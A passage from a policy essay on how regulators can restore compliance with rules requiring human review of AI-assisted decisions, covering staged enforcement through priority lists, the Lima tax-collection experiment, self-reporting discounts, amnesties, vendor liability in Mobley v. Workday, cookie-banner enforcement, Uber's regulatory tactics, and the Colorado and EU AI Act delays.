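These results depend heavily on the enforcer knowing which firms are violating. If it instead picks its 50 firms at random, each firm faces a 5% risk however the others behave. A lone violator then expects to pay only $100,000, so near-full compliance is no longer stable. If the enforcer knows whom to investigate but can prove only half its cases, the tipping point falls from 500 firms to 250. If it can prove fewer than one case in ten, violation always pays. An enforcer therefore needs good leads and good evidence both to maintain high compliance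 and to restore it.

### Publishing an order of priority

An enforcer that cannot get more staff can still restore compliance by announcing whom it will pursue first. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a blog post setting out Kleiman's argument, gives an example with two people. Complying costs Al and Bob $10 each, the penalty is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one of them. If both violate the rule, each expects to pay $7.50, so both violate it. If the enforcer announces that it will punish Al first, Al complies, which leaves Bob as the only possible target, so he complies too.

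The same reasoning works for the 1,000 firms. The enforcer publishes a numbered list of them and promises to pursue violators in that order. The first 50 firms would certainly be fined if they broke the rule, so they comply. Firms 51 to 100 foresee this and know they are next in line, so they comply too. After twenty steps every firm complies, and the enforcer has not had to investigate anyone.

Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) note in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* that participants in laboratory experiments seldom think more than two or three steps ahead. They therefore tested a version that proceeds in stages, with 13,432 people who were late with their property taxes in Jesús María, a fairly wealthy district of Lima. The district could seize money from about 400 bank accounts a month. Under its usual system, it informed all debtors at once, sent legal writs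 to most of them, waited for a quarter and then seized money from some. For a randomly chosen half of the people in the experiment, it instead sent warnings to about 400 at a time, saying that it would seize the money unless they paid by a deadline, on average six weeks away. As people paid, the next debtors in line took their places.

Over five months the district collected 9.2% more from the second group than from the first, or about 7.5% more after correcting for a few large payments. It seized money almost equally often in both groups (533 and 531 times), so the gain came from using the same capacity differently. It also sent the second group about a third as many notices and writs. Afterwards the district adopted a simpler version of the system.

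These results support the theory only in part. People in the second priority rank barely responded, and those told they were in the lowest rank were slightly less likely to pay. A firm far down a published list might likewise conclude that the state does not care about its conduct for now, even if it used to comply out of duty. Legal writs raised payment about as much as top priority did, although the district enforced them weakly. This suggests that many debtors react to an official letter without calculating their risk.

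A more serious difference between unpaid taxes and unread files is that a labour inspector can't see whether managers have started reading the files. When a debtor in Lima paid, the district saw the money arrive and could turn to the next person. The inspector has to keep checking the firms at the top of the list, which uses up the capacity that compliance was supposed to free.

If checking a firm always takes a full investigation, the enforcer does best to concentrate on a subset of firms (Lando and Shavell 2002, *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*). In the paper's example, taxpayers gain $100 from a false claim and risk a $1,000 penalty. Auditing everyone at a rate of 6% deters nobody, but auditing only people whose surnames begin with A to M, at 12%, deters half the population. Similarly, if the enforcer spreads 50 inspections over 450 of the 1,000 firms, each of the 450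 faces an 11% risk of inspection and an expected penalty of about $222,000. Those 450 then comply, which reduces the number of violators from 1,000 to 550.

The enforcer can check the remaining firms only if compliance is cheaper to prove, for example through a test with inserted errors run by an auditor whom the state assigns. Lando and Shavell also specify that the enforcer must announce which firms it is targeting and that firms must find it hard to leave the targeted group. If the list begins with employers of more than 500 people, a company might split into subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Their argument also assumes a fixed budget. If the state could hire more inspectors at the same cost each, concentrating them would have no advantage.

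The order of the list should reflect how much each investigation can achieve. The Lima researchers ranked debtors by

(1 − q) × D / (q × λ),

where D is the tax owed, q the probability that the person will not pay, and λ the work needed to seize the money. For a review rule, D could be the number of people a firm dismisses each year, q the probability that the firm holds out, and λ the hours an investigation takes. A call centre with 400 dismissals, a 10% chance of holding out and a 100-hour investigation scores 36. An office with four dismissals and a 10-hour investigation scores 3.6, so the call centre comes first.

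Evidence from criminal justice is mixed. The review *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* emphasises that focused deterrence programmes depend on warning potential offenders directly and explicitly. The Volokh Conspiracy post cites Hawaii's HOPE programme, which swiftly jailed probationers for a short time after each breach. A trial in Hawaii found large falls in drug use and arrests, but a later experiment with about 1,500 probationers in four other states found no overall fall in new arrests. Companies may respond better than probationers because they plan further ahead, though nobody seems to have tested this with an AI rule.

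### Discounts, warnings and amnesties

A firm that has already faked a year of reviews gains little by starting to comply now, because an inspector can still fine it for last year. The enforcer therefore has to offer to reduce or waive penalties for past violations if the firm starts to comply.

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Kaplow and Shavell show how a reduced fine can lead firms to report their own violations. A firm with a 5% risk of a $2 million fine for a past violation expects to pay $100,000. If the enforcer offers a slightly smaller fine for self-reporting, the firm will report. Deterrence hardly changes because violating still costs about the same, and the enforcer no longer has to find these firms.

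The discount alone would not end mass non-compliance, because a firm that reports must also start to comply, which means giving up $200,000 a year. In the bad outcome, a silent violator expects to gain $200,000 and pay $100,000 in fines, so it would stay silent even if reporting were free. But suppose the enforcer names the firm as one of 100 from which it will choose its 50 investigations. If none of the 100 reforms, each has a 50% risk of the fine and loses $800,000 on average, so a firm would do better to report if the reduced fine were below that amount. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) supports combining the discount with a threat to named firms. It found that US industrial plants were more likely to report their own breaches of environmental law if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them.

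Warnings cost the state even less and suit firms that misunderstood the rule. The state can start with a letter, then move to an inspection, a fine and finally an order to stop using the software. But if every firm is entitled to a warning before any penalty, a calculating firm will fake its reviews until it receives one. Colorado's new act limits this problem by letting the attorney general skip the sixty-day notice for knowing or repeated breaches. The state could also offer warnings only during the law's first year.

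A general amnesty has the same weakness on a larger scale, because firms that expect another one will wait for it. Jesús María had ruled out tax amnesties for two years before the experiment, which Kapon and colleagues think made its threats more credible. In the laboratory study *Amazing Grace* (1990), Alm, McKee and Beck found that people paid less tax after an amnesty unless stricter enforcement followed. An amnesty for faked reviews should therefore happen once, end on a fixed date and come with a published list of the firms the enforcer will visit next.

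### Acting against vendors

If four vendors supply 900 of the 1,000 firms, an enforcer that can run 50 investigations can investigate all four vendors. It could require their software to block a dismissal letter until a reviewer has opened the evidence, and to log what she opened. She might still not read the evidence, but the vendors' customers could no longer skip the step by accident, and the enforcer would have comparable records from all of them.

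The most important test of vendor liability so far is Mobley v. Workday, the lawsuit by the applicant who received a rejection at 1.50 a.m. Its claims concern discrimination, and none depends on a duty of human review. Workday supplies so many employers that its software handled almost a million job applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let claims against the company proceed on the theory that employers had delegated screening to it and it acted as their agent. She rejected the separate theory that it was an employment agency, as The National Law Review explains.

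In May 2025 the judge in the AI bias suit against Workday provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to pursue their age claims together, even though they had applied for different jobs at different companies, which may have used the software differently (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). In March 2026 she held that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants sue over a practice's discriminatory effect (HR Dive, 2026). Such private claims have become more important because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop relying on discriminatory effects in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

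The case now depends on whether one court can judge the software for everyone. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent a class that could include millions of applicants. They argued that individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complex to be realistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, they also say that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether it disadvantages certain groups.

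Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the judge to dissolve the existing age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), Workday argues that each customer configures the software differently, that employers make their own decisions, and that most customers never used one of the three disputed functions. Workday also denies that its tools discriminate. The judge plans to hear the class request in March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software unlawfully disadvantaged anyone.

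Infobae notes that if the judge accepts Workday's argument, the applicants who joined the age group could still bring individual claims. Courts would have to handle those claims one at a time, which brings back the capacity problem. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software for personnel, payroll or purchasing, though many of them don't use the screening tools. The argument is also awkward for the employers that do, because if Workday proves that its customers make the decisions, each customer has to answer for how it made them. The National Law Review stresses that employers remain liable under discrimination law in either case.

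Vendor liability would work less well for SB 947, because the act's duties fall on the employer and a vendor can't tell whether a manager thought about a file. Some employers also build their own tools or use a general chatbot, so an enforcer that acts against vendors first still needs to visit those employers.

### Cookie banners

Many websites break European cookie rules, even though violations are easy to detect. A website needs a visitor's consent before it stores advertising cookies on her device, and since 2018 the GDPR has required that consent to be a free and clear choice. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used one of five leading consent tools. Only 11.8% met the minimum requirements, which included making refusal as easy as acceptance. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) tested 560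 European websites and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them. Some sites recorded consent after the visitor had refused.

Software can find many of these violations from outside, so the main limit on enforcement was how many cases anyone would pursue. In May 2021 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies, with instructions for fixing their banners, and gave them a month to do it. By noyb's count, the companies corrected 42% of the violations, but 82% of the companies left at least one in place. noyb then filed 422 formal complaints.

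That year, the French data protection authority sent formal notices to organisations in batches of a few dozen, which resembles enforcement in stages. It also fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their sites made cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Google then added a button in Europe for refusing all cookies. The authority later reported that the share of popular websites setting more than six third-party cookies fell from 24% in January 2021 to 12% in August 2022. Other changes in online advertising may explain part of the fall.

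Violations remained common. *Automating Cookie Consent and GDPR Violation Detection* (Bollinger et al., 2022) found at least one potential violation on 94.7% of nearly 30,000 websites, though its count included lesser faults, such as cookies that a banner failed to describe. Action against a shared supplier was slow. In 2022 the Belgian authority fined IAB Europe, the advertising association behind a widely used consent framework, and ordered it to correct the framework, but litigation over the decision lasted until 2025.

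In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the cookie consent rule, arguing that people had grown tired of banners. Websites would have to let visitors refuse with one click, browsers could send a visitor's choice automatically, and some low-risk cookies would no longer need consent. The fatigue came partly from the rule and partly from companies that had made refusing tedious, so those companies helped discredit the rule they were avoiding.

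### Uber and regulatory entrepreneurship

Some companies break a rule openly because they expect to change it. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), Pollman and Barry define the term as pursuing a line of business in which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Such companies tend to start by breaking the law or operating in a legal grey area, grow before officials can react, and then ask their customers to defend them. Growth protects them, as a large number of violators does in the capacity model, because it makes a ban politically risky.

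Uber followed this course in many cities. In December 2014 it began operating in Portland, Oregon, without permission. The city sued, Uber withdrew for a few months, and the city then legalised the service. The New York Times revealed in 2017 that Uber had used a program called Greyball to show a false version of its app to officials who tried to catch its drivers, in Portland and elsewhere. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the number of cars. Uber added a feature to its app showing customers how long they would supposedly wait under his plan, and the city soon shelved the plan.

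Later enforcement mostly changed how Uber operated. New York capped the number of new vehicles in 2018 and then set minimum pay for drivers. In 2015, France forced Uber to suspend UberPop, which used unlicensed drivers. London refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017 and again in 2019, the second time after finding that unauthorised drivers had carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber continued to operate during its appeals and won the licence back after changing its procedures. Cities recovered some control over safety and pay several years after Uber arrived, but few removed the service.

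A call centre that fakes its reviews could hardly use this strategy, because no customers would campaign for its right to dismiss people without anyone reading their cases. A lender that approves loans in seconds might do better, because its borrowers would notice if human review delayed every application until the next day but might not know how many people the software had wrongly refused.

### Delaying or repealing a limit before anyone can break it

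When most firms break a rule, its opponents can argue for abolishing it because it burdens honest firms and restrains no others. This argument was not available in the two most prominent retreats from AI limits, because neither set of duties had started to apply.

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's first AI act in May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to revise it before it took effect. In August 2025 they delayed it from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it. Its duties never came into force, so non-compliance can't have caused the repeal. Businesses had complained about the expected cost from the beginning. Federal pressure grew when an executive order of December 2025 singled out the act for criticism, and x.AI challenged the act in court. It is hard to tell which of these mattered most.

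The new act is consistent with the complaints about cost. The old act required employers to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination, as HR Dive notes. According to The National Law Review, the new act provides for human review where the old one required risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Colorado therefore removed the duties that involve the most work before a system makes any decision, and kept a duty that applies only after an adverse decision.

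The EU gave different reasons for postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Commission argued that the technical standards were late and that many member states had not yet set up the authorities needed to apply the rules. The missed deadlines support this, although industry had also lobbied for relief. Without standards, vendors have no agreed way to show that their systems comply. If the duties had applied on 2 August 2026, many firms that wanted to obey might have been in breach on the first day. Fear of mass non-compliance may therefore have contributed to the delay, but this is an inference.

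Each delay also gives vendors less reason to prepare for the next deadline, which is now December 2027. A vendor that spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained nothing over one that waited. The Commission could reduce this problem by announcing now that it will issue its own specifications by a certain date if standards are still missing, as the Act allows.

### Enforcing, redrawing or dropping the limit

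When most firms break a rule, the rule may be at fault. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators usually regulate new technology before they know enough about it, and that the resulting laws protect large companies and soon go out of date. He would rely instead on general law, which prohibits fraud whatever tool the fraudster uses. Mobley v. Workday gives his view some support, since the plaintiffs rely on discrimination laws that predate AI hiring tools by decades. But general law does not provide every protection that a human review requirement does. American employers can often dismiss someone without a reason, so an employee who loses her job because software mixed up two files may have no claim unless a statute requires a person to review the decision.

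Dickinson also warns that officials may enforce laws selectively against people they dislike. A priority list would make this easy if officials could freely choose which firms to list. To prevent this, officials should publish the ranking formula before applying it and let firms challenge errors in the data.

A human-review rule may also block better decisions. In the earlier example, review made decisions less accurate overall when the software was wrong in fewer than about 0.7% of cases. Firms that skip review of such software save money and may also make more accurate decisions on average. But a rule can be useful even if it is widely broken. American drivers broke the national speed limit of 55 miles per hour in large numbers until Congress abolished it in 1995. *Long-Term Effects of Repealing the National Maximum Speed Limit in the United States* (Friedman, Hedeker and Richter, 2009)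 estimated that the higher limits that followed caused about 12,500 deaths in ten years.

The share of firms that break the limit is a poor guide to whether it is worth keeping. Legislators can learn more by asking firms that tried in good faith to comply whether they understood the rule, what compliance cost them, and which mistakes their reviewers found.

| What the evidence shows | Sensible response |
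|---|---|
| Firms that try to comply succeed, and their reviewers prevent serious mistakes | Enforce in stages |
| Firms that try to comply cannot tell what the rule requires | Redraw the wording and keep the duty |
| Review prevents serious mistakes in some decisions but few in others | Limit the duty to the first group |
| Too few investigations are possible, but most firms share a few vendors | Put part of the duty on vendors |
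| Review adds errors and gives the affected people nothing else they value | Drop it and require tests of the software |

In the example, honest review costs the company $200,000 a year and corrects 140 wrong decisions, or about $1,400 for each. An agent wrongly dismissed and out of work for three months loses about $10,400 in wages, so the review looks worthwhile if many of the 140 decisions are dismissals. With the better software, the review corrects only 14 decisions, at about $14,300 each. A legislator could then drop review for warnings and keep it for dismissals, where the loss is greatest.

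Leaving the rule in force without enforcing it is probably the worst choice, because honest firms would keep paying for reviews that their competitors fake.
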